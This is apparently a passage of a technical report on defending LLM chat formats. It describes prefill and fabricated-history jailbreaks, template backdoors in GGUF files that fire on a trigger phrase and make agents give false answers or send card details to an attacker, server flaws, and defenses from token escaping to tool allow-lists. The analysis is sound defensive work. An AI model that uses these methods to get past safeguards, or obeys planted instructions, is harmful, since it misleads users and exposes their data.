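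Several reasoning models often wrote the harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these responses as successes in their success rates. A hosted service that hides the reasoning would withhold the material from users, but a person running the model can read all of it.

Simple openings have become less effective. ChatBug's fixed phrase worked on Llama 3 84.2% of the time. Across six recent models, a general phrase of agreement worked only 19.6% of the time on average, though the requests and judges were different. A phrase that named the topic averaged 47.1%, and the most effective kind of opening, which imitated an internal system message, averaged 73.7%. Developers may have trained newer models to recover from the most obvious openings without teaching them to recover in general.

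### Anthropic's limits on prefill

A hosted service can refuse a half-written reply, known as a prefill. Anthropic now does so, after years of offering prefill as a feature. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended prefill to developers for forcing a format such as JSON, skipping introductions and keeping Claude in character. By October 2025, Anthropic did not support it in extended thinking mode, in which Claude reasons at length before answering.

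The full restriction came in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. Requests that end with a partial assistant message now return an error on the 4.6 models and later ones, while older Claude models still accept them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes prefill as "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". Its guide for developers, *Prompting best practices*, instead attributes the change to better models that no longer need prefill for most purposes.

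The two reasons are compatible. Prefill was hard to keep because the same mechanism that developers had legitimately used to get past unnecessary refusals also lets attackers get past necessary ones. The server can't determine from the field which kind of refusal the caller wants to avoid.

Anthropic suggests replacements for each use. Developers who need a fixed format can use structured outputs, which make the reply follow a declared schema. To resume an interrupted answer, a developer can quote its ending in a user message and ask Claude to continue. The model then receives the quoted text as user input.

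Some requests end with an assistant message even though no one intends an attack. In a post titled *Bug* on Google's developer forum, a user described sessions in the coding tool Antigravity that ran normally for several turns and then failed because Claude no longer supported prefill. The user suspected that the tool had put an assistant message last by mistake.

Anthropic's decision doesn't reflect a general practice. In their February 2026 study, Struppek and colleagues noted that several providers' APIs supported prefill.

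### Inventing whole turns

Even if an API rejects a half-written assistant reply at the end of a conversation, a caller may still be able to insert finished ones earlier. Anthropic allows developers to do this. It acknowledges that Claude Opus 4.6 remains vulnerable, though less so than other models, to a false history in which Claude has already cooperated with a harmful request.

*Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) describes the Context Compliance Attack, which takes little skill. The caller invents an assistant reply that discusses a sensitive subject and offers details, then adds a user message that accepts the offer. The attack needs no optimization or special characters. Russinovich and Salem, who work at Microsoft, tested it on 18 models with 11 tasks, from a profane rant to instructions for making ricin. They made five attempts at each task,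 counted the task as a success if any attempt worked, and checked every output by hand.

Most models complied with most tasks. Both Llama 3.1 models and Gemini 2 Flash complied with all 11, and OpenAI's o1 complied with 6. The two Llama 2 models refused all 11. Llama 2 had also been the most resistant of the open models in ChatBug, and Jiang and colleagues attributed its low rate of harmful answers to strong safety training. That suggests training can make a model less influenced by replies attributed to it, though nobody has tested whether the same training explains both results.

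Russinovich and Salem didn't report how the models answered the same requests without the invented history. Some of the milder tasks might have succeeded anyway, so the results table can't show how much the history contributed.

*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) isolates that contribution by presenting the same attack content as a series of earlier turns or as one long user message, and comparing both with the bare request. The separate turns worked best on every model, the single message came second and the bare request last. Even so, the single message succeeded 73.5% of the time on average by the looser of two standards and 29.0% by the stricter one. Much of the attack's effectiveness therefore comes from its story, and using the role fields to split that story into turns makes it more effective.

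### Proving that the history is genuine

Russinovich and Salem propose two remedies for hosted models. The provider can store each conversation and add only the new message from the caller, which leaves no old turns to edit. They warn that storing every user's history could be expensive. Or the provider can let the caller keep the history but sign it, using a secret key k to compute a short code from the whole conversation:

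code = F(k, message 1, …, message n)

The caller sends the code back with the next request, and the server recomputes it. Anyone who changes even one word can't produce the matching code without the key. The calculation has to cover the whole conversation, because if the provider signed each reply separately, a caller could copy a genuine "Yes, go ahead" from one conversation into another.

Anthropic has built something close to this for Claude's reasoning, though not for its ordinary replies. Its API returns the reasoning in an encrypted "thinking block", which the developer sends back with later requests. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, which covers Claude on Amazon's cloud, a signature field lets the API verify that Claude produced the block. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announced a second check on 1 September, which makes Claude Fable 5.1 return an error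 if the caller has changed the system prompt, the tools or any message before the block.

Anthropic says the check is meant to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's output without permission. A caller could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it by editing the part of the conversation that comes before an encrypted block. At first the check applied only to API accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. Anthropic's *Release notes* for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 extend it to every account on those models.

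The check wasn't designed to stop jailbreaks, and its rules allow an invented history. A conversation that the caller made up entirely contains no thinking blocks, so the server has nothing to verify. A caller who edits a real conversation can choose to have the affected blocks dropped instead of receiving an error. Anthropic also lets developers add a turn written by another company's model to the end of a conversation without invalidating the earlier thinking, so the server has to accept assistant text that Claude never wrote.

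Developers who have honest reasons to edit earlier turns or tools are affected too. Applications that summarise old turns, insert reminders or change the tools partway through may need rewriting, and Anthropic offers server features for each of these. Cleaning up after an attack also becomes harder. If the bank finds a malicious instruction in an old invoice and deletes it, Anthropic advises also deleting every thinking block after that point, which leaves Claude to work without that reasoning.

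A gateway can make the protection less predictable. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, warns that enforcement on Claude Fable 5.1 depends on which provider serves the request. The same edited conversation might succeed with one provider and fail with another.

### What Open Responses requires

The Open Responses specification provides for stored history. A caller can name an earlier response by its ID, and the server must then load everything that went into that response and everything that came out. The model receives

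earlier input + earlier output + new input

in that order. A caller who uses this feature can't rewrite an old reply, because the server takes the old reply from its own records.

But the specification also lets a caller omit the ID and send the full conversation, and some callers depend on this. For example, a bank that doesn't want its conversations stored can turn storage off. Over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open between requests, the server can then keep the latest state in memory. Under the specification, a client that loses the connection should start again and send the whole context, so the server must rely on the caller's version.

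A history stored on the server may still contain false turns. The request format accepts assistant messages as input, so a caller could invent several turns in a first request, get a response and refer to it by its ID in a later request. The server would then reload the invented turns. Storage guarantees that the history hasn't changed since the server received it, but not that the model wrote every reply in it.

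Open Responses also has a field for encrypted reasoning but leaves its format and cryptographic properties to each provider. One compliant server could tie the reasoning to the exact conversation, as Anthropic does, while another could encrypt it without checking the surrounding messages. Under the specification, clients are expected to treat the contents as unreadable, but this doesn't stop an attacker from moving a block to a different conversation.

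A stricter rule could require servers to mark the assistant turns they generated and treat the rest as unverified. Rejecting unverified turns outright would block sample answers, edited summaries and conversations that began with another provider. Models would instead have to be trained to rely less on these turns, but the specification's message format has no label for them.

### When the attacker runs the model

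These measures do little to stop someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it themselves. That person controls the server, so they can write any conversation history, remove any check and start the reply however they like. They can replace the missing API feature with a few lines of code.

Russinovich and Salem suggest building the signature check into the model itself, so that it rejects any history without a valid signature. But a self-hosted model generates its replies on its owner's machine, so that machine needs access to the signing key, and the owner can use the key to sign invented replies too. The owner can also change the model's weights to remove the check.

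People can already get around safety training by changing a model's weights. Struppek and colleagues tested versions of three models that other people had altered to remove the tendency to refuse. Without any prefill, these versions gave harmful answers to 78.2% of requests on Qwen3-Next Thinking, 91.6% on Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98.3% on the larger gpt-oss. Better resistance to prefill would still make misuse harder for people who can't find or make such a version, but it wouldn't stop those who can.

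The limits are more useful when the attacker isn't the owner. If the bank runs Llama 3.1 on its own server, its customers have no more control over that server than they would over Anthropic's. The bank can store the history, accept only new user messages from the app and write every other field itself.

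## What risks come from shared template and server software?

A bank that runs Llama 3.1 on its own server can keep customers from editing the conversation, but it still depends on other people's code for the model server, the chat template and perhaps a gateway. Many organisations run the same few programs, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one of them can use it against many targets, however well the model has learned to respect roles. Most of these flaws are ordinary software security problems. Developers can usually patch them, unlike a model's tendency to trust the wrong text.

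### Backdoors in chat templates

Developers commonly write chat templates in Jinja2, a language also used to generate web pages. Jinja2 has conditions and loops, which templates need for special cases such as tool calls. The server runs the template's code for every request.

That code usually comes with the model. People who run models themselves often download a GGUF file, which contains the model's weights, tokenizer settings and chat template. Companies such as Meta typically publish the full-size model, and volunteers then compress it for smaller machines and publish the result as GGUF. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1.8 million of these files on Hugging Face in April 2026. If the bank downloads a volunteer's GGUF version of Meta's model, it also gets a chat template that a stranger could have edited.

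The same study shows that the stranger could download a GGUF file, swap in a new template and publish the file again. The weights stay the same, so the stranger needs no access to training. They don't need access to the bank's server either, because the bank installs the file itself.

For a list of messages m, the original template produces a string T(m). The altered template produces

T′(m) = π ⊕ T(m) if the latest user message contains τ

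T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

where τ is a trigger phrase and π is a hidden instruction, formatted as system text and placed ahead of the bank's own rules. The attacker picks a phrase that users are likely to type anyway. Without it, the two templates produce identical strings, so the bank's tests would find nothing wrong unless they happened to include the phrase. A log of the bank's API requests wouldn't show the hidden instruction either, because the template adds it after the request arrives.

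The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. In one test, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, answered that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% with the clean template to 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger. Adding the trigger to the clean template made little difference. Within the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma families, larger models followed the hidden instruction more consistently, and Llama-3.1-70B got only 0.2% of the questions right. More capable models may therefore be more vulnerable, since the attack relies on the model following instructions in system text.

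In a second test, the hidden instruction told the model to include the attacker's web address in its answer. On average, models did so 91% of the time for a visible link, 81% for a link inside an invisible comment and 68% for an encoded link. They never did so without the trigger. The figure for encoded links is less precise than it looks, because every model's rate is a multiple of 20%, which would be unlikely if each had answered 100 independent questions.

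The attack also worked on four programs for running models: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to between 2.4% and 7.6% on all of them. The attacker has to adapt the template to each model family because role markers differ, but all four programs run whatever template comes in the file.

Fogel and colleagues then used AgentDojo and a similar suite called Agent Security Bench to test whether a trigger could make an agent carry out an attacker's task. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

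| Model | AgentDojo, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, no trigger | Agent Security Bench, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9 | 3.5 | 83.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9 | 15.0 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2 | 7.0 | 15.8 |

Without the trigger, the AgentDojo rate never exceeded 0.8%. On Agent Security Bench, an attack succeeds if the agent uses a tool the attacker added, and gpt-oss-20b sometimes chose that tool without any hidden instruction.

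The researchers describe Qwen3-8B's low attack success rate on AgentDojo as a side effect of how it reasons, not a safety property. But in about 46% of the attacks that failed on this model, its reasoning led it to reject the hidden instruction and continue the user's task, which is what the bank would want. The comparison with the other two models is also uneven, because their hidden instruction already contained the details of the tool call.

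Two demonstrations used unmodified agent software. In the first, the template's trigger was the text of an online checkout form. In all four trials, a shopping agent sent the customer's name, address and full card details (all invented) to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as normal. In the second, a developer asked a coding agent to make a web application "production ready", and the agent added a script from the attacker's server without mentioning it.

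Defenses that reword the prompt had little effect. AgentDojo's method of marking off tool output made no measurable difference, because the hidden instruction isn't in the tool output. On Agent Security Bench, an added warning cut the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but left the agent unable to complete any legitimate task. None of the tested defenses restricts what an agent may do. If the bank's software required a customer's approval for every new payee, that rule would still apply to a transfer triggered by a poisoned template.

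Hugging Face's security scans, which look for malware and unsafe ways of storing data, raised no warning when the researchers uploaded several of the altered files. That isn't surprising, since the added lines are ordinary Jinja2 and detecting the attack would require interpreting the purpose of the inserted instruction. When the researchers reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it wasn't a vulnerability in its platform. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

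The bank could use a tool released by Fogel and colleagues to compare the template in its file with the one the model's developer published. A template is readable text, so the added lines would be visible, unlike a backdoor trained into the weights. But many organisations change templates for good reasons, so a difference doesn't prove an attack, and someone still has to read the changed lines.

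### Templates that attack the server

Some malicious templates target the computer that runs the model. The table lists four documented flaws in the software that handles templates.

| Software | What the attacker does | Effect | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-cpp-python (May 2024) | gets someone to load a malicious model file | runs commands on the machine | 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 | 0.2.72 |
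| vLLM (October 2025) | sends a costly template in a request | server stops responding | 0.5.1 to 0.10.2 | 0.11.0 |
| vLLM (November 2025) | sends a long request with a misused setting | other users' requests have to wait | 0.5.5 to 0.11.0 | 0.11.1 |
| SGLang (April 2026) | gets someone to load a malicious model file | runs commands on the server | before 0.5.11 | 0.5.11 |

The first flaw, CVE-2024-34359, was in llama-cpp-python, a library that lets Python programs use llama.cpp. According to *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024), an entry in OSV's public database of open-source software flaws, the library ran a model's template without a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps a program away from the rest of the system. The template could therefore reach Python's own functions and use them to run any command. The library ran a bundled template only if it didn't recognise the format, but a malicious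 template wouldn't match a known format. The person who found the flaw demonstrated it by altering a small Qwen model's template so that chatting with the model created a file on the computer.

Almost two years later, SGLang turned out to have the same flaw. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported in April 2026 that the part of the server that ranks documents by relevance ran templates without a sandbox. The attack took effect when a server that had loaded a malicious model received a ranking request. CERT/CC recommended using Jinja2's sandbox but got no response from SGLang's maintainers, and its note still listed no patch a week after publication. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected, which implies that 0.5.11 contains the fix.

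A sandbox doesn't stop the backdoors that Fogel and colleagues tested, because those templates only add text to the prompt, as templates normally do, and don't run commands.

Attackers could exploit the vLLM flaws through API requests, without a malicious model. The vLLM server accepts OpenAI's request format with some extra fields, one of which let callers supply their own chat template. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2013* (2026) explains that a template with many nested loops could use up the server's processing power or memory. Blocking the template field wasn't enough, because callers could also replace the server's template by putting a whole template in another field, which passed extra settings to the template.

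GitLab's *CVE-2025-61620* (2025) dates that advisory to 7 October 2025. Six weeks later, OSV's *GHSA-69j4-grxj-j64p* (2025) described a second problem with the same settings field. A caller could use the field to make the server tokenize a very long message while all other requests waited. Operators who had installed version 0.11.0 to fix the first flaw therefore had to update again.

The Hacker News (2026) groups the October vLLM flaw with those in llama-cpp-python and SGLang, but the vLLM flaw's known effect was much milder. An attacker could use it to make a server unavailable, but not to run commands. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-61620* rates the flaw as moderate, partly because an attacker needs an account or some other way to supply templates.

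A caller who can choose the template can also leave out the role markers, which reopens one of the two jailbreaks in ChatBug.

### The LiteLLM compromise

Gateways such as LiteLLM attract attackers because they may hold an API key for every provider they use. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched the computer for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, then sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own.

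LiteLLM's developers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran as part of its release process. Trivy had been compromised in an earlier attack. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the compromised scanner exposed a token for publishing packages. The attackers could then upload their versions to PyPI without touching LiteLLM's source code on GitHub. They didn't exploit the way LiteLLM handles messages.

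In *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, describes an attempt to hide it. Someone using the owner's account closed the public GitHub discussion, and hundreds of bots flooded it with spam.

The official accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between the upload and the quarantine, when it blocked further downloads. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI imposed the quarantine. LiteLLM also advises users to check their systems if they installed the package at any point in a period of more than five hours.

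PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. That isn't a count of victims, since an automated system may download a package every time it builds a program. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, so the share of installs that fetched a malicious version was roughly

119,000 ÷ (152 minutes × 1,700 per minute) ≈ 46%

which fits PyPI's own estimate that 40% to 50% of installs simply take the newest version. The others had presumably "pinned" an older version, meaning that they told the installer exactly which one to use. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway with everything it needs, pinned its packages and escaped the attack. On the other hand, a bank could have installed a malicious version without ever choosing LiteLLM, because some agent software installs it automatically.

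The chat format didn't cause this attack. Datadog Security Labs describes it as one stage of a campaign that had already hit Trivy, the JavaScript package registry npm and the security company Checkmarx. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, the campaign compromised telnyx, a package for telephone services. Any popular package with a stolen publishing token would have been at risk. The shared format may still have made the damage worse by helping one gateway become popular and encouraging organisations to keep several providers' keys in one place.

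### Scanning for compatible servers

Attackers also search the internet for model servers that their owners have left open. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, runs decoy servers that record who contacts them. Starting on 28 December 2025, two internet addresses probed at least 73 model endpoints and generated 80,469 sessions in eleven days. They sent requests in OpenAI's and Gemini's formats for models from all the major families.

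Their questions were harmless. The most common message was "hi", and another asked how many states there are in the United States. GreyNoise thinks the senders wanted to find out which model was answering without triggering an alert. They seemed to be looking for badly configured gateways that would pass a stranger's requests on to a paid service. The same two addresses had previously tried to exploit more than 200 other vulnerabilities, so GreyNoise attributes the campaign to a professional attacker. It says a second campaign against the same decoys probably came from security researchers or bug bounty hunters.

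Zenity Labs also recorded automated scanning for model servers. Nine of the ten busiest source addresses already had a bad reputation with security services. Zenity Labs' list of paths to watch includes "/v1/chat/completions", which it describes as common to all OpenAI-compatible chat servers.

A known path makes this kind of search cheaper. The number of requests a scanner needs is roughly

requests = internet addresses × request formats × model names

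A shared API format lets an attacker scanning for open servers send the same message to the same path at every address, instead of trying many formats at each one. The scanner can also recognise success automatically, because the replies have the same structure. The attacker can then use an open server immediately by pointing an ordinary client library at it.

A shared format saves attackers a limited amount of work. The scanners that GreyNoise recorded weren't deterred by a second format, because they tried both. Zenity Labs lists two paths that belong only to Ollama, so a single popular program can be worth scanning for even if it has its own interface. Knowing the path also doesn't help against a server that requires a valid key. Both companies observed probing, but neither measured how many real servers the scanners found or what the scanners did with them.

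### What sharing adds, and what it repairs

Some flaws in this software don't involve roles or templates and would exist whatever format it used. NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability database, describes two such flaws in vLLM. In one, a faulty security check let a malicious model run code on the server. In the other, two files allowed code supplied with a model to run even when the operator had chosen not to run it.

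The template flaws depend on the shared design, specifically the convention that a model file contains a program for the server to run. If the file only listed the model's markers as data, the server would have nothing to execute and an attacker would have nowhere to hide a condition. But templates need some logic to handle tool calls and reasoning modes, so Fogel and colleagues argue for checking who wrote them rather than restricting them.

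Shared code also lets one repair protect many users. When vLLM's developers released version 0.11.0, every organisation running vLLM could get the fix from the same place. But a repair protects only the programs that use the repaired code. Fixing llama-cpp-python in 2024 did not protect SGLang, which accepted the same kind of malicious file, because each project had its own code for running templates.

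Shared templates could also make review easier. Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates among the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, or one for about every 575 files. Hugging Face could check each distinct template once and look more closely at any new one. Legitimate changes would still need review, but the number of templates is small enough to make this practical.

The advisories for these template flaws don't record how many servers have been patched, but the LiteLLM figures give some idea of how quickly a fix would spread. The 40% to 50% of installs that take the newest version received the malware within minutes of its release, and they would receive a security fix just as quickly.

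PyPI suggests configuring installers to ignore releases less than, for example, three days old. A bank that did this would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM versions, which were available for under three hours. But it would also get urgent fixes three days late, so PyPI recommends combining the delay with a tool that checks for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and Renovate, which update packages automatically, skip the delay for security fixes by default.

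## Which defenses can be enforced outside the model, and do they hold?

The software around a model can fully control which tokens reach the model and which of its tool calls take effect. Controlling tokens stops a forged marker from becoming a reserved token, but an attacker who searches can usually find other text that works nearly as well. Controlling tool calls is more dependable, because a blocked transfer doesn't happen even if the assistant attempts it after reading malicious instructions in an invoice. Detectors and written warnings are weaker than either control, since they work only when a program or model judges the text correctly.

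### Reading a marker as ordinary text

Web programmers have long dealt with a similar problem through escaping. If a customer's name contains a less-than sign, which begins a command in a web page's code, the page's software replaces the sign with a short code that makes the browser display the sign without acting on it. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says that a tokenizer that turns marker text in its input into special tokens can create vulnerabilities "equivalent to SQL injection attacks".

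A tokenizer can escape a marker by encoding it as ordinary tokens. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* describes a setting for this, which is off by default, so a marker stays one token. In its example, turning the setting on splits a three-character marker into three ordinary tokens.

OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, is stricter and by default raises an error when text contains a marker. A comment in its source code warns that special tokens can be used to "trick a model". Developers can instead set tiktoken to treat markers as ordinary text, as PyTorch does in torchtune, its library for fine-tuning models.

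Returning an error when the input contains a forged marker stops the forgery, but it can also block legitimate work. Someone who put a marker in an invoice couldn't impersonate the bank's customer, but could prevent the assistant from reading the invoice. A customer who pasted in a page about chat templates would also get an error. Treating the marker as ordinary text avoids both problems.

The server has to do this before it loses track of where each piece of text came from. Once the chat template has joined the messages into one string, a forged marker looks the same as a real one, and switching on Hugging Face's setting for the whole string would break up the template's own markers as well. Zhan and colleagues therefore encode the parts separately:

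tokens = E(text before) ⊕ E′(tool result) ⊕ E(text after)

Here E is the normal tokenizer and E′ is a copy that does not check for markers. The server can identify the tool result by its label in the request, even if the model would have ignored that label.

This encoding has almost no effect on normal use. It changed no tokens in 545 tool outputs from AgentDojo and 17 from InjecAgent, on three models. Tokens change only in text that quotes a marker, such as documentation about chat templates. On 57 AgentDojo tasks without any attack, the agent completed 69.0% with the defense and 64.9% without it, a difference that chance could explain. That test could reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more, so the unchanged tokens are better evidence that the encoding doesn't disrupt normal use.

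### Markers that the standard setting misses

Hugging Face's setting applies only to tokens that a model's developer has flagged as special. Many models also have tokens that mark the start and end of a tool call or tool result, and developers often add these without the flag. Hugging Face notes that the setting doesn't split added tokens that lack the flag.

Developers may have a good reason to leave the flag off. The flag also determines which tokens software can hide when it converts a model's output back into text, and a program that looks for tool calls in the output needs to see the tokens that mark them. But leaving the flag off for this reason leaves a gap in the protection of the input.

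Zhan and colleagues measured how common the gap is among the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face that had a chat template and a tokenizer that loaded without custom code. For each model, they encoded every added token with the setting on and off, and looked for tokens that stayed whole both times. They then checked that an attacker could get those tokens into a prompt by typing them in a message.

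The 400 models had 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, which cover 255 models, the setting left at least one tool-related marker untouched, counting the markers for the start and end of a model's reasoning. Each of the 33 had between 1 and 19 untouched markers, with a median of 4. Qwen3 had 6, GLM-4.5 had 10 and DeepSeek-V3.1 had 13, while Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss had none. In four models, the setting also left a role marker untouched, so it wouldn't fully protect them even against a forged system or user turn.

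The researchers tested whether the gap matters by building an attack from these markers alone, which the setting would have left in place. The attack closed the real tool result and opened a fake second one. On all four models tested, it succeeded more often with the reserved tokens than with ordinary ones, by between 9.4 points on Seed-OSS-36B and 19.9 on Qwen3-32B. However, a forged system turn was more effective than a fake tool result on every model, by 18 to 51 points, so the setting still blocks the more dangerous markers.

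A bank could run the same check on its own model before relying on the setting. To fix the gap, a programmer might skip the search for markers by calling the tokenizer's inner splitting routine directly. This shortcut drops spaces at the start of a text, loses some accents and returns nothing for an emoji, so a customer's name could reach the model misspelled. It raises no error, and the programmer might miss the problem because they would probably test the plain English characters of a marker, which the routine handles correctly.

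Zhan and colleagues' encoder skips the search for markers and keeps the other steps. Kimi-K2 needs an extra step because five of its tool markers have numbers inside the ordinary vocabulary, so normal splitting could produce them. For that model, the encoder considers every way to split the text, rules out any that uses a reserved number, and picks the remaining split with the fewest tokens. At least one split always remains because all text is stored as bytes, and the vocabulary has a token for each of the 256 possible bytes.

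### An attacker who tries other spellings

With this encoder, no text in an invoice can produce a reserved token. An attacker can still misspell the markers or replace them with something else, since the encoder doesn't interfere with text that isn't a marker.

Zhan and colleagues tested this with InjecAgent's direct-harm attacks. They wrote six respelling rules in advance, then generated more candidates until they had 115 to 133 for each model. They tried every candidate on 110 cases, then ran the most successful one on 400 new cases. The table gives the attacker's best success rate in percent.

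| Model | No defense | Defense, six respellings | Defense, wider search | Points removed after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7 | 74.9 | 81.2 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0 | 52.8 | 92.2 | 5.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0 | 26.3 | 70.4 | 1.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 33.0 | 72.6 | 12.2 |

The defense looks strong against the six fixed rules on every model except Qwen3-8B. On Llama 3.1, it lowers the attack success rate from 98.0% to 52.8%, about what the attacker could achieve with plain words. The wider search raises the rate back to 92.2%. On three of the four models, an attacker could replace the reserved tokens with ordinary ones and recover most of the attack's effect.

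The comparison with escaping fails here because a database follows an exact grammar, so a character that merely resembles a quotation mark is not treated as one. A language model learns its response to markers from examples and can respond similarly to input it never saw used as a marker. The server can guarantee which numbers reach the model, but not how the model responds to them. Changing that response requires training, the approach used by methods such as StruQ and SecAlign.

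The search also took little computation. Trying each candidate on 110 cases takes about 12,600 to 14,600 short trials per model, which anyone with suitable hardware could run on a downloaded copy. So the encoding mainly protects against people who copy a published template without adapting it. The bank should still use the encoding because it requires few resources, but shouldn't count on it when deciding what the assistant may do.

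### Delimiters, warnings and repeated instructions

A developer who uses another company's hosted model can't choose how its tokenizer works, but can put delimiters around untrusted text. In 2023, a course on prompt writing produced in partnership with OpenAI recommended this. *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection* (Willison, 2023) shows two ways around it. The first is to type the delimiter inside the untrusted text, which seems to end the quoted part early. An application could prevent that by removing delimiters from the text or by choosing random ones each time. The second attack uses no delimiters. In Willison's example, the untrusted text contained a finished summary, as if the model had already done its task, and then a new instruction, which the model followed.

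Willison argued that no choice of delimiter solves the problem, because the difference between instructions and quoted text is "flattened down to that sequence of integers". This is true of delimiters made of ordinary characters. Reserved tokens are a partial exception because escaped text can never contain their integers, but the wider search shows that models don't treat this difference as a firm boundary.

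Chang and colleagues tested three defenses of this kind in *ChatInject*, using Qwen3 and Grok-3. The first put symbols around each tool result and told the model never to obey anything between them. The second repeated the user's request after the tool result. The third warned the model to ignore instructions in tool results, including any that used role labels or chat templates. Even with these defenses, attacks with forged templates or invented conversations succeeded more often than basic attacks did with no defense.

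This comparison shows that an attacker could more than make up for the defense by adding forged markers or a persuasive story. It doesn't show how much each defense weakened a given attack, because the attack and the defense changed at the same time. All three methods rely on the model to distinguish the customer's words from the invoice's, and a forged turn is designed to make the model confuse the two.

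### Detectors and template stripping

A detector checks each tool result before the assistant reads it. Chang and colleagues tried two, an openly available classifier from the security company Protect AI and the commercial service Lakera Guard. Both lowered the success rate of every type of attack.

The detectors were less effective against invented conversations with plain labels than against the same conversations with forged markers. The researchers conclude that the detectors react mainly to the special tokens and less to the manipulation. An attacker could therefore leave the markers out. On Qwen3, this might not make the attack much less effective, since the plain-label conversation succeeded 60.9% of the time on AgentDojo when there was no defense.

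The detectors also prevented the agent from doing useful work. When either detector flagged anything in a tool result, the system discarded the whole result. Protect AI's classifier flagged many harmless results, which often left the agent with blank output. The agent also completed fewer tasks with Lakera Guard.

Discarding everything means even a correct warning can ruin the task. If a real invoice contains one malicious sentence, the bank's assistant also loses the amount, the due date and the supplier's name, and can't answer the customer's question. An attacker who only wanted disruption could plant suspicious text in documents to stop assistants from using them. Removing just the malicious sentence would preserve more, but the detector would have to find exactly where the attack begins and ends.

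Template stripping is a narrower defense. A filter deletes known role markers from tool results, which should turn a forged turn back into a plain-text injection. Chang and colleagues tested whether small changes to the markers could defeat such a filter. They randomly deleted, replaced or inserted characters, altering a tenth of each forged template, and attacked Qwen3, gpt-oss and Llama 4. The altered templates still worked better than the corresponding plain-text attacks on all three models.

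The experiment measured how well damaged markers work on the models, not how many a real filter would catch. A filter could also look for near matches, but it would then delete more harmless text. Unlike separate encoding, stripping also changes the document. A customer who asked the assistant to explain a page about chat templates would get an answer based on a page with its examples missing.

### Blocking tool calls

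The request schema offers a defense that works even when the model confuses roles. In Open Responses, a caller can give the model the full list of tools but allow it to use only some of them. If the model calls any other tool, the server must reject or suppress the call.

In the specification's example, a user asks for a summary of sales data and a draft of a follow-up email. The request includes one tool that fetches the sales report and another that sends email, but allows the model to call only the first. The model can write the draft, and no text hidden in the sales report could make it send anything through the email tool.

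Open Responses describes the field mainly as a way to preserve cached work, since changing the allowed list, unlike changing the tool list, doesn't alter the start of the prompt. This also makes the field convenient for security, because the bank can allow transfers at the start of a conversation and disallow them as soon as the assistant opens an outside document.

The bank can block calls to many tools without the provider's help. When a model calls a function that the bank hosts, it only produces a request, and the bank's software controls whether the function runs. The requirement that the server block calls matters more for tools that the provider runs, such as OpenAI's file search, because these can finish before control returns to the bank.

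A reliable block puts a limit on attacks that holds for any model:

attack success rate ≤ share of attacks that allowed calls can carry out

Limiting the available tools is most useful in InjecAgent, where the attacker needs a different tool from the user in all 510 direct-harm cases. If an application allowed only the user's tool, none of these attacks could succeed, even against Llama 3.1 with forged reserved tokens. This follows from how the cases are built and isn't a measured result. It also assumes that the application knows in advance which tool the request needs, which is easier for a single lookup than for an AgentDojo task with 18 tool calls.

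The same limit is useless in the AgentDojo task where a user asks the agent to pay a bill, because the user and the attacker both need the tool that sends money. The allowed list contains only tool names, so it can't restrict amounts or recipients. The bank needs a check in its own software, such as asking the customer to approve any new payee.

Blocking the assistant's tools also doesn't affect what it writes. A malicious invoice could still cause it to give the customer a false account number, and the customer might then pay that account themselves.

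### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

An allowed list limits the available actions, but the model still chooses among them after reading the invoice. Some designs remove that choice. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which shares some authors with AgentDojo, presents one called CaMeL. Zhan and colleagues summarise it as isolating untrusted data from control flow, the order in which a program carries out its steps.

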